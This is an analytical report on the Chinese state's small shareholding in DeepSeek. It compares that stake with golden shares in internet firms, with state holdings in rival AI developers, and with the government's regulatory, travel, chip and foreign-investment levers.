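Accounts of these five internet deals describe appointments and rights, but none reports a state director or shareholder blocking a decision. Such disputes may simply stay private, or companies may drop a plan once they expect an objection. The reported motives for the deals concern video and news. Four of the five deals came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and large AI models were not yet a major concern for internet regulators at the time.

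### Control, formality or protection

Observers disagree about how much these shares matter. Sayari (2026) takes the strongest view, that they can give the government control over content and major investment decisions, including a veto. Sayari's business depends on customers who worry about hidden ownership, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor who later explained the AI fund's investment in terms of chips, made a similar point to Global Finance while at the University of Hong Kong. She said the stakes in Sina and ByteDance had let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and influence content more directly.

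Weibo's annual report supports all three of her points, at least for Weimeng's rights. For ByteDance, the public evidence clearly supports only her point about the director.

Others doubt that a 1% share adds much to the power the government already has. Trivium China's *Kuaishou sells golden share* (2022) said that foreign media had "made a fuss" over the Kuaishou deal. The best argument for this view is that regulators had already used their own powers to stop the financial company Ant Group from listing and to bar the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers. With those powers, the government has little need for a director on a company's board to get a video taken down.

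Having a director on the board still lets the state see a company's plans early. At Weibo, the veto also covers certain financings, which a content regulator would not normally decide. So the shares probably give the state some influence beyond regulation, though much less than "government control" suggests.

Companies may also welcome a state shareholder as protection. The talks over Alibaba and Tencent came as Beijing was preparing to relax its crackdown on the industry, according to South China Morning Post's *China's government to take 'golden shares' in Alibaba, Tencent*. A company that had been through the crackdown might have thought better relations with the government were worth giving up 1% of a subsidiary. Tencent reportedly wanted a state agency from Shenzhen, its home city, to take the stake instead of the Beijing-based fund that had invested in Alibaba's subsidiary.

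Tencent's preference is weak evidence that it welcomed the deal. A company that expected a state shareholder in any case would also try to choose the least troublesome one, just as ByteDance tried to limit the stake to its Beijing subsidiary. Investors were not reassured either, since Alibaba and Tencent shares fell when the plans became public.

### How the AI fund's investment differs

The AI fund is an industrial investor backed by the industry ministry and the Ministry of Finance. The holders of special management shares are linked to the internet regulator or state media, and the directors identified in the reports came from those bodies. This suggests that the AI fund holds its stake in DeepSeek for industrial reasons rather than to supervise what the chatbot tells its users.

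But the regulator's fund also makes ordinary investments, so the holder's identity doesn't settle the question. Both it and the AI fund bought shares in Beijing Kling, the company into which Kuaishou is moving its video model. According to Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026), the regulator's fund is paying 400 million yuan for 0.33% and the AI fund 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14%. Both are paying the same price per share as Tencent, another investor.

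Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) sets out the main terms of that round, which do not favour the state. Every investor, including the AI fund, has the same right to redeem its shares at the original price plus 8% a year. Some important decisions need the consent of investors who together supplied more than half of the money, and the AI fund supplied less than 7%. The shares with extra votes belong to Beijing Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, whose 3% of the company carries 23.62% of the votes, so the AI fund's share of the votes, 0.90%, is smaller than its share of the company.

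Kuaishou therefore has both kinds of state shareholder. A broadcaster owns 1% of a subsidiary that works with it on content, and state funds have invested in the AI business on the same main terms as private investors. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks more like the second arrangement, but the fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors.

The prices show the same difference. Beijing ByteDance Technology raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan when the state invested, and WangTouZhongWen paid 2 million yuan for its 1%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price was exactly 1% of the registered capital, with no premium for the value of the business.

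| Purchase | Price paid (yuan) | Registered capital bought (yuan) | Price per yuan of registered capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| WangTouZhongWen in Beijing ByteDance Technology | 2 million | 2 million | 1 |
| The AI fund in Beijing Kling | 1.4 billion | 1,097,518 | About 1,276 |
| The AI fund in DeepSeek, first round | 980 million | About 46,000 | About 21,300 |

Companies can set their registered capital high or low, so the gap between Kling and DeepSeek means little. It matters more that the AI fund paid about the same price as private investors in both companies. By contrast, WangTouZhongWen paid a token sum for a stake in one of the world's most valuable internet businesses. That makes sense only if the stake was valuable mainly for its rights or if the subsidiary kept little of the profit. Both may be true, as they seem to be at Weibo.

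The AI fund owns shares in DeepSeek's main company rather than a subsidiary, and this is the only respect in which it could have more influence than the holder of a special management share. DeepSeek raised its money in yuan from investors in China, so the state did not have to invest through a subsidiary of a foreign-listed parent. If the fund's shares carried a veto over research or financing, that veto could affect all of DeepSeek's work, whereas the veto at Weimeng applies only to Weimeng.

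The AI fund can vote and is free to sell its stake, which gives it a better position than Tencent has in the holding partnership. But it has much less influence than WangTouTongDa has at Weimeng. WangTouTongDa has a board seat and a veto as well as an ordinary vote, and the vote alone would not have given it any real influence.

### Whether "golden share" is the right term

On the available evidence, the term doesn't fit the DeepSeek stake. In 2016 the media regulator advised a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. The AI fund has less than 0.5%, and no source reports that it has a board seat or review rights. "A small state shareholding with an ordinary vote" is a clumsier description, but it doesn't imply undocumented powers.

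The first of these requirements matters least. If the fund had 0.28% and a veto over DeepSeek's model releases, "golden share" would be a fair name for it. Three discoveries would justify using the term:

- **A veto or consent right.** It could be in DeepSeek's articles or in a private agreement with Liang.
- **A director chosen by the fund.** The register would not show who had nominated a new director, but a past job at Guozhi or one of the two ministries would be a strong clue. A seat without a veto would be a weaker case, similar to what is publicly known about ByteDance.
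- **A separate stake for the internet regulator's fund or a state broadcaster.** The closest match to the earlier cases would be 1% of a subsidiary that runs DeepSeek's chatbot, bought for a token sum and with a board seat.

The separate stake is the easiest to miss, because it might not appear in DeepSeek's list of shareholders. A reader would also have to check the shareholders of its subsidiaries for the China Internet Investment Fund or a company whose name begins with WangTou (网投). A chatbot answers the public's questions, which makes it similar to the news and content businesses where the state first took such shares. The state could take one in DeepSeek without changing the AI fund's stake.

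## Comparing the stake with state holdings in other AI developers

Chinese AI developers commonly have state shareholders. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes a technology sector that thrives on state-backed money, and DeepSeek's closest rivals have all taken some. State holdings in these rivals are a better comparison for the AI fund's stake than those in the internet companies, because the rivals also build large models and raised money in the same years.

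### How common state investors have become

Fortune reported in May 2026 that before 2018, government-linked investors joined fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year, and that in 2025 they joined more than 140. The count comes from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analyst note by the data company PitchBook. The total number of AI deals in China rose only from 932 in 2017 to 1,013 in 2025, so market growth explains very little of the increase.

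PitchBook sorts investors into ten types, including "government", which the note doesn't define. A ministry's or a city's own fund would presumably qualify. A private venture firm that manages state money probably counts as venture capital, and a state-owned company such as China Mobile may count as a corporation. On that reading, the AI fund's purchase at DeepSeek would count as a government investment, but the public money behind CATL's and Monolith's funds would not. The number of deals involving some state money is therefore probably higher than 140.

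The note reports 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, out of a total of 1,013, which suggests a share of about 14%. But the two numbers may not be comparable, because the note also reports 1,205 deals with venture capital firms, more than the total. The breakdown by investor type must count some deals more than once or include deals that the total leaves out.

PitchBook's list of the largest AI deals also includes a doubtful $700 million round at DeepSeek, listed as closing on 14 August 2025. Other accounts agree that DeepSeek took no outside money before June 2026. This is a reason to treat the note's dollar totals with care, although one bad entry can't explain a fourteenfold rise.

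The rise may be partly due to foreign investors pulling back. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, firms such as Goldman Sachs financed the first internet giants, including Alibaba, before 2018. But Tng and George found that deals with foreign investors made up only about a tenth of the money invested in AI even at their peak, between 2018 and 2021. The fall in private Chinese investment probably mattered more, since the total value of AI deals dropped from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10.5 billion in 2025.

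The count is weak evidence about deals as large as DeepSeek's, because the median AI deal in 2025 was worth $5.6 million. The AI fund alone paid about 26 times that amount in June.

### Five developers on one set of measures

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) compares the owners of five independent model developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership, follows each shareholder back to its final owners and calculates each final owner's *look-through stake*. If a fund owns 10% of a developer and a city owns half of the fund, the city's look-through stake in the developer is 5%, even though the city is not a registered shareholder.

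This method can attribute a stake to someone who owns it only on paper. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0% to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders. Their combined 2.7% nearly equals the 2.8% that Tencent held through Hangzhou Chengli after the first round. The most likely explanation is that Tencent invested through a Chinese company that Tencent's founders own on its behalf.

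WireScreen puts the state's share at 0.28% in DeepSeek and 18.1% in Moonshot, but this exaggerates the difference. WireScreen traced the ownership of the funds on Moonshot's shareholder register, whereas for DeepSeek it relied on press accounts of the June round and counted only the AI fund. The table uses about 5% for DeepSeek, the combined stake of the AI fund and the known state investors in the second round. That figure still omits small public holdings in some of the private funds.

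| Measure | DeepSeek | Moonshot | StepFun | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the figures | November 2026 | August 2026 | January to April 2026 | January to August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Total state share | About 5% | 18.1% | Not known | Not known | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |
| Largest state holder | China Mobile and CITIC Securities, 1.32% each | National pension reserve, 7.4% | Not known | Not known, but below 12.6% | Not known |
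| Central or local | Mostly central | About half each | Both | Shanghai | Mostly local |
| How the state invested | AI fund directly, the rest through a partnership | Through funds | Not known | Not known | Partly through city-owned companies |
| State board seat | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Special rights for state investors | AI fund votes and can reportedly sell early | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
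| Founder's position | Over 99% of votes | 51.8% of the Beijing company | 99% of the Chinese company, before a restructuring | 72.1% of votes | 30.2%, with allies |

The last row mixes votes and shareholdings because the companies' records differ. Moonshot's 51.8% is its founder Yang Zhilin's stake in the Chinese operating company. Many of Moonshot's investors probably hold their shares in a parent company abroad, which doesn't appear in Chinese records. So neither Yang's 51.8% nor the state's 18.1% is a share of the whole group.

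StepFun shows how misleading the Chinese register can be in such cases. The company's last register in WireScreen's records shows a 99% founder holding, although outsiders had financed the company for years. In April 2026 StepFun dismantled its two-layer structure and became a joint-stock company, but WireScreen did not yet have the new register. Investors linked to the city of Shanghai and the insurer China Life had joined StepFun's January funding round. The size of that round is uncertain, with Fortune reporting $717 million and PitchBook $567 million.

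Wallstreetcn's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* (2026) names MiniMax among several newly listed companies that Shanghai's state investors had backed when private funding was scarce. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder with 12.6%, so any state investor must hold less. State investors have little prospect of outvoting the founder, Yan Junjie, whose shares carry extra votes and gave him 72.1% of the total when MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. After the company sold more shares in July, he held 22.7% of the capital, and WireScreen still described him as in control.

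### The state money behind Moonshot's shareholders

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, and none of them is a government body. They include Yang, several funds and Tencent's investment vehicle. By tracing the funds' investors, WireScreen found eighteen government bodies with a combined look-through stake of 18.1%.

The largest is the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages China's national pension reserve and has 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau is next with 2.7%, followed by the central government's state-asset regulator with 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou with 1% and Shanghai's state-asset regulator with 0.8%. The other thirteen are provincial, city and district offices, which together hold 4.9%. In total, central bodies hold 8.7% and local ones 9.4%.

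WireScreen also lists 4.5% for state-owned companies and 3.6% for government guidance funds, but it warns against adding these to the 18.1%, presumably because the categories overlap.

Much of this money seems to have arrived recently. In July 2026 凤凰网科技 reported that a pension-reserve fund for technology in the Yangtze delta and a Shenzhen growth fund had become shareholders in Moonshot. The company's registered capital rose from 1 million to about 1.524 million yuan at the same time. The new capital is 34% of the enlarged total, more than enough to account for the state's entire share. Two months earlier, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) had named China Mobile, a Beijing AI fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group as other new state investors.

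The pension reserve invests in funds whose managers normally decide how to vote, so an 18.1% look-through stake doesn't give the state 18.1% of the votes. The eighteen bodies are in much the same position as China Mobile at DeepSeek, though their votes are spread among several managers instead of all going to the founder.

Private investors still play a large part at Moonshot. The venture arm of the food-delivery company Meituan led the May round, and Alibaba and Tencent were already shareholders, according to Cheng.

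### How Zhipu's city investors add up

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and took money from investors in several cities before it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. In one month in early 2025, it raised money from firms owned by two cities. The first round brought in more than 1 billion yuan, and its investors included Hangzhou Municipal Construction Investment Group and Shangcheng Capital, both under Hangzhou's city government (The Standard, *Alibaba Backed Zhipu raises 1 billion yuan as DeepSeek heats up AI*). Huafa Group, a conglomerate owned by the city of Zhuhai, then invested another 500 million yuan, or $69 million (The Standard, *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*). Shanghai investors added $140 million as Zhipu prepared to list (TMTPost, *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*).

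The prospectus gives government bodies 4.9% of the company, according to WireScreen. A rough calculation tests whether this figure covers all the city money. It uses Zhipu's last known valuation before these deals, about $3 billion in May 2024:

1. Huafa's $69 million would buy about 2.3% of Zhipu.
2. If the two Hangzhou companies had supplied the whole 1 billion yuan, or about $138 million, they would have got about 4.6%.
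3. The Shanghai investors' $140 million would buy about 4.7%.
4. These stakes add up to 11.6%. Zhipu then raised $559 million at a post-money valuation of $6.57 billion when it listed, according to PitchBook, so new shareholders received about 8.5% of the company. That would reduce the cities' 11.6% to 10.6%.

The result is more than twice the figure in the prospectus. A higher valuation in 2025 would explain part of the gap, because the same money would have bought fewer shares, but it can't explain all of it. To get only 4.9%, the cities would have had to buy at an average valuation of about $6.5 billion, but Zhipu was worth only about $6 billion at the listing price before the new money came in.

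Therefore, either private investors supplied part of the Hangzhou round or the 4.9% leaves out some state-owned companies, and both are likely. WireScreen separates government bodies from state enterprises at Moonshot, and Huafa would count as a state enterprise. The state's full share of Zhipu is probably somewhat above 4.9%, even without counting Tsinghua's 3.5%.

There is no sign that the cities vote together at Zhipu. The only shareholders WireScreen reports as *acting in concert*, or agreeing to vote together, are the founders and their allies, eight shareholders with 30.2%. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Shanghai compete for AI companies, so they may well want different things from Zhipu. Hangzhou also backs other developers. In October 2026 its state investors put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee's company, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures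 Hangzhou state investment* (2026). The city does not appear on the shareholder register of DeepSeek, its best-known AI company.

The cities' votes could matter at Zhipu even without an agreement, because the founder group has no majority. Suppose each share carries one vote and holders of 70% of the shares take part in a meeting. Winning an ordinary vote would then take just over 35% of all shares. The founder group's 30.2% would fall short, but the government bodies' 4.9% would bring the total to 35.1%, enough to win. The AI fund's votes can't change the result in this way at DeepSeek, because Liang wins with or without them.

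### What happens to special rights at a listing

Investors in private companies often negotiate rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a veto, a board seat or the right to sell their shares back. The Hong Kong exchange generally requires these rights to end when a company lists, so that people who buy shares on the market are not at a disadvantage. If Zhipu's city investors had any such rights in 2025, they have probably lost them.

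Some rights are also written so that a listing makes them irrelevant. For example, the AI fund and the other investors in Kling's round have a redemption right that applies if Kling misses its deadline for going public, so it can no longer be triggered once Kling lists.

Hong Kong allows some technology companies to list while their founders keep extra votes. MiniMax's founder kept his, and its outside investors became shareholders with ordinary votes.

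Regulators in mainland China also generally expect companies to end special agreements with investors before listing. If the AI fund has an undisclosed veto at DeepSeek, the fund may therefore have to give it up before DeepSeek lists in Shanghai. A right at a subsidiary is easier to keep. Weibo was already listed when the state took its 1% of Weimeng, and the veto at Weimeng still exists.

### The AI fund's stakes in DeepSeek's rivals

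The AI fund also owns shares in DeepSeek's competitors. Moonshot is the closest because, like DeepSeek, it publishes large models that anyone can download. The speech-recognition company iFlytek builds language models too, while Kling makes video models and barely competes with DeepSeek.

| Company | AI fund's stake | Amount paid (billion yuan) | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Probably 0.39% | About 1.96 over two rounds | Direct vote, reportedly no lock-up |
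| Moonshot | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| iFlytek | 0.80% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Kling | 1.14% | 1.4 | Right to sell shares back if there is no listing |

The most important missing figures are those for Moonshot, whose Series F round the fund joined in July 2026. The Paper's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* reported that the round raised more than $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $35 billion, so the new investors together got about 10% of the company. 财新网 says only that the AI fund took part, but 战投观察 says it led the round, and lead investors usually supply a large part of the money. Even a tenth of the round would have cost about 2.4 billion yuan and bought about 1% of Moonshot. That is more than the fund seems to have put into both DeepSeek rounds, and the stake would be more than twice the size of its stake in DeepSeek.

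If the fund did lead the round, Moonshot may be its largest investment, even though DeepSeek has received more attention.

A shareholder in two competitors gains little when one takes customers from the other. It may prefer that they avoid a price war, use the same chips or share research, and it may pass information between them. Economists call this the problem of *common ownership*, and it is a reasonable concern when the ministry that oversees the industry also backs the shareholder.

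The fund has little power to act on such a preference as a shareholder. It can't outvote Liang at DeepSeek, and its likely stake in Moonshot is also small. It could more realistically use information from DeepSeek, whose books it can ask to inspect, but the Moonshot investment gives DeepSeek a reason to refuse. The fund may also just want to own part of whichever developer succeeds, which would suit an industrial investor that doesn't need to choose between them.

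Private companies own stakes in more of these rivals than the AI fund does. WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five developers and Alibaba in three, and both companies also build their own models. Tencent's indirect stake in DeepSeek is about ten times the AI fund's. If common ownership weakens competition in Chinese AI, Tencent is a more obvious cause than the fund, though it has no vote at DeepSeek.

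Other state investors have also backed more than one AI developer. China Mobile has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and investors linked to China Life have backed DeepSeek and StepFun. China Mobile's investment fund also holds shares in iFlytek. In April 2025 China Mobile named iFlytek as one of 21 companies in a joint AI programme, all from the fund's portfolio, according to 战投观察.

China Mobile could affect competition more easily through its ordinary business than through its shareholding. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that China Mobile could build Moonshot's AI agent into its telecom services and give Moonshot steadier access to computing power. That would give Moonshot an advantage over DeepSeek that the AI fund could not easily match, because the fund has no customers or data centres to offer.

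### What is unusual about DeepSeek

The stake's small size is its least distinctive feature once all the state investors are included, though it is the one press accounts repeat most. The state's 5% of DeepSeek is close to the 4.9% that government bodies held in Zhipu at its listing. It is well below the 18.1% at Moonshot, although some of that gap may be because one company's investors have been traced further than the other's.

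Private money also came before state money at the other developers. WireScreen found that none of the five began as a state company and that the state invested later, usually through funds. SenseTime, an older AI company that works on facial recognition, followed a similar path. When the American government put SenseTime on an investment blacklist in December 2021, shortly before its Hong Kong listing, the company delayed the share sale and turned to Chinese investors, several of them state-backed.

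DeepSeek's rivals had raised money from private venture investors for years before most of their state shareholders arrived. DeepSeek's only earlier money came from Liang and High-Flyer, so the AI fund came in with the first outside investors. Liang had no earlier outside investors whose voting rights he had to honour, which made it easier to offer everyone except the fund a place in a partnership without votes.

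Liang also has unusually strong control of DeepSeek. WireScreen puts his economic interest at 81.6% in August 2026, which agrees with the July register, but he controlled more than 99% of the votes. At MiniMax, the founder's 72.1% is enough to win ordinary votes, but other shareholders cast more than a quarter of the total. At Zhipu, the founders need support from others whenever turnout is high.

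The stake is most unusual because the AI fund is the only outside investor with a direct vote in DeepSeek. Tencent is a direct shareholder of Moonshot's Beijing company, and anyone who buys shares in Zhipu or MiniMax gets a vote. State investors at those companies are one of several groups of voting shareholders. A 0.39% voting stake in Zhipu would attract no attention, although it would be more likely to decide a vote there.

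## Separating the stake from the government's other means of influence

Chinese officials had ways to influence DeepSeek well before the AI fund became a shareholder in July 2026. They encouraged it to use Huawei's chips, screened potential investors and decided whether some of its staff could travel abroad. They could do all this without owning shares, so the stake matters only where it lets the state do something it could not already do.

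### Rules for chatbots and data

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Article 4 bans content that threatens state power or national unity. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, these rules already shaped its chatbot, which declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

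Article 19 also lets officials ask where a model's training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. A shareholder has no such right. Officials can suspend a provider's service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem. The industry ministry was one of the seven agencies that issued the measures, so it had regulatory power over DeepSeek before it had any connection to one of the company's shareholders.

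Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for a criminal investigation or to protect national security. Such requests rarely become public, and no request to DeepSeek is documented. The best-known use of China's data laws against a technology company is the internet regulator's fine of about 8 billion yuan against DiDi in July 2022. The fine was more than three times the value of the AI fund's DeepSeek shares at the second round's price.

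### Travel and access to DeepSeek's leaders

In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's executives had barred some research staff from travelling abroad freely. It also reported that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder reported that staff had to hand in their passports, and that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had given the order (*Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*).

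The government's role became clearer on 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that agencies now required some AI specialists at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other private firms to get approval before going abroad. Some engineers previously only had to report their trips, according to the story, which ThePrint carried as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Officials chose people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but applying them to private firms was unusual.

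This report appeared three weeks before the first round closed. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first travel limits at DeepSeek to 2026, a year too late, which makes them look more closely connected with the funding round than they were.

### Chips and computing power

Chinese officials have often influenced chip purchases by giving buyers advice and asking them awkward questions. After R1's success, they encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend line. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarizes a Financial Times story.

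DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported the delay to DeepSeek's new model on 14 August 2025. The same week, officials demanded that technology companies justify their orders of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*. So officials could get DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips almost a year before the state owned a share, but they could not make training on them work.

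The state is also a large customer and a supplier of computing power. In February 2025 China's three state-owned telecoms operators added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services, and many local governments began using them. This use gives officials less influence over DeepSeek than they have over a company that sells them software, because anyone can run DeepSeek's open models without paying DeepSeek.

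Access to computing power probably matters more to DeepSeek than the fund's stake. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek cannot buy as much computing power as it needs. If officials can influence who gets Huawei's newest chips first, they have strong leverage over the company, but no public account shows them using such leverage.

### Foreign buyers and the Manus case

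The government's most forceful documented intervention in a Chinese AI company's ownership was its order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, but in summer 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

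On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess Meta's deal with Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Business Today's *China blocks Meta Manus deal amid rising scrutiny over AI tech transfers* (2026) reported that the assessment covered technology exports, foreign investment and national security. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

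The National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus on 27 April and told all the parties to withdraw. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* describes the order as a one-line statement. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order gave no explanation and referred to the Manus "project" rather than a specific company, perhaps to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore one. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told users it was returning to independent operation and would delete some data created since 29 December, the day Meta acquired it.

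The legal basis was a set of rules on foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains how they work:

1. A foreign investor must notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services.
2. Officials have 15 business days for a first look, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend.
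3. They can then approve the deal, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If it has already gone through, they can order the parties to undo it.

Under the rules' broad definition, an investor with less than half the shares has control if its votes can materially influence board or shareholder decisions, or if it can otherwise materially influence the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology. The definition applies only to foreign investors, but it is useful for assessing the AI fund's influence. The fund's 0.39% of the votes is far too little to give it control under this definition. But officials already have some influence over staffing and technology, because they approve researchers' travel and press the company to change its chips.

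The government therefore doesn't need the fund's vote to stop a foreign takeover of DeepSeek. Zhou adds that the review can cover shares bought on a stock exchange, so the government would keep this power after DeepSeek's planned Shanghai listing. In practice, the power also extends to smaller investments. The Next Web reported that in late April 2026 several agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American money unless they had clearance. Moonshot received this instruction before the AI fund first invested in it in July.

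Separate rules on technology exports may require a company to get approval before sending models, source code or training methods abroad. DeepSeek releases its models online worldwide, and no official has publicly tried to stop it. If officials wanted to, they would be more likely to use these rules than a shareholder vote.

### Listings, party branches and meetings with leaders

A company that wants to list on a Chinese exchange has a reason to please officials long before it applies. According to The Next Web, officials signalled in the spring of 2026 that firms incorporated abroad would find it harder to get approval, and Moonshot and others considered moving their legal home back to China. DeepSeek was already a mainland company, but its plan to list in Shanghai gives officials similar influence over it.

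The Communist Party can also have a branch inside a private firm. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide conditions for party activities, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are at least three party members. In a private firm the branch has no legal power over business decisions, though it can pass messages between the party and the firm. There is no documented case of a party branch changing a decision at DeepSeek, so on present evidence this is the weakest of the channels.

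Liang has also met the country's leaders in person, attending a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and one with President Xi Jinping four weeks later. The government could therefore communicate with him directly without owning shares in the company.

### What the shares add

The table compares the two positions for several things the government might want from DeepSeek. It assumes that the AI fund has only ordinary shareholder rights.

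| Aim | Without shares | With about 0.39% |
|---|---|---|
| See DeepSeek's accounts | Tax officials can inspect them | The fund can read the financial reports and ask to see the books |
| Learn how a model was trained | Regulators can demand an explanation | No right to this |
| Keep researchers in China | Agencies can refuse permission to travel | No power |
| Stop a foreign takeover | Security review can prohibit it | The fund can vote against it and lose |
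| Move DeepSeek to Chinese chips | Officials can press it and discourage Nvidia orders | The fund can argue for it |
| Suspend the chatbot | Regulators can order it | No power |
| Profit from DeepSeek's growth | Only through taxes | The fund gets its share of the gains |

The fund's right to regular financial information mostly changes which part of the state sees DeepSeek's accounts. Tax officials could already inspect them, but don't normally pass what they find to an investment fund.

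Attending shareholders' meetings adds little to the government's influence, because decisions about models and chips rarely come up there and officials could already question Liang informally.

The AI fund's financial interest in DeepSeek is also new, though too small to restrain a determined ministry. If officials again pressed DeepSeek to train on chips that delayed its next model, the delay would now lower the value of the fund's shares. That might make Guozhi a useful ally for Liang in an argument between agencies.

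### What DeepSeek has done since June 2026

DeepSeek has moved closer to Huawei since the AI fund invested. Shan and Patel report that on 30 September it published versions of several of its programming tools that work on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on those chips for its own customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's figures, relayed by 凤凰网科技, show that the typical user waits 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and that a fully loaded chip earns about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices.

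DeepSeek's release of its inference code helps the state's chip policy. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that several shares linked to Huawei rose by the daily limit the day after the release. DeepSeek said it wanted to help other teams use Chinese chips.

DeepSeek's move toward Chinese chips began long before the AI fund took its stake. In August 2025 it released V3.1, a model tuned for Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). In early 2026 it gave Huawei early access to V4 and withheld the model from American chipmakers. Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to Baptista. When V4 came out in April, DeepSeek said the price of the larger version could fall sharply once Huawei's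 new Ascend 950 systems were widely available in the second half of the year. The shift since July is roughly what DeepSeek had forecast before the fund invested.

DeepSeek's work with Huawei also has a good commercial explanation. Shan and Patel describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering and leading models that Huawei needs to prove that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028, partly because of pressure to build an all-Chinese system. That pressure may well come from the government, but it already existed in 2025.

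DeepSeek's openness hasn't visibly changed either. The company released R1, V3.1 and V4 openly before the state fund took its stake, and Liang promised in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open models. The fund might approve of this policy, but didn't introduce it.

The pause in fundraising could easily be mistaken for an effect of the stake. Around 25 July, less than two weeks after the AI fund appeared in the company register, DeepSeek told some prospective investors in the second round that it would not sign agreements in the coming days. A transcript of remarks attributed to Liang had just spread online. The remarks, about China's dependence on Nvidia and its persistent lag behind the United States, were probably unwelcome to officials promoting Chinese chips.

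Fan and Li report that DeepSeek paused the talks because Liang was annoyed by online reports about what he had told investors. They could not verify the transcript. Their sources mention no government objection, so their account gives no evidence that the new state shareholder stepped in. The pause was also short. DeepSeek had reopened the talks by 5 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026), so if an official did want the round stopped, that had little effect.

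If the stake had any effect, it was most likely on the choice of investors, because state investors supplied a much larger share of the money in the second round than in the first. The AI fund's presence may have reassured them, or Guozhi may have introduced some of them. But the second round was about twice as large, so DeepSeek needed more big investors, and Zhejiang officials had been screening investors since early 2025. DeepSeek might have turned to China Mobile and CITIC Securities even if the AI fund had never invested.

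### What would count as evidence

To attribute any of these changes to the stake, we would need to know what DeepSeek would have done without it. The closest comparison is a similar developer in which the AI fund has no stake. Suppose DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips rose from 30% to 60% of its computing in the year after the stake, while the other developer's rose from 30% to 55%. General pressure and better chips would then explain 25 points of DeepSeek's increase, and the stake would explain at most 5.

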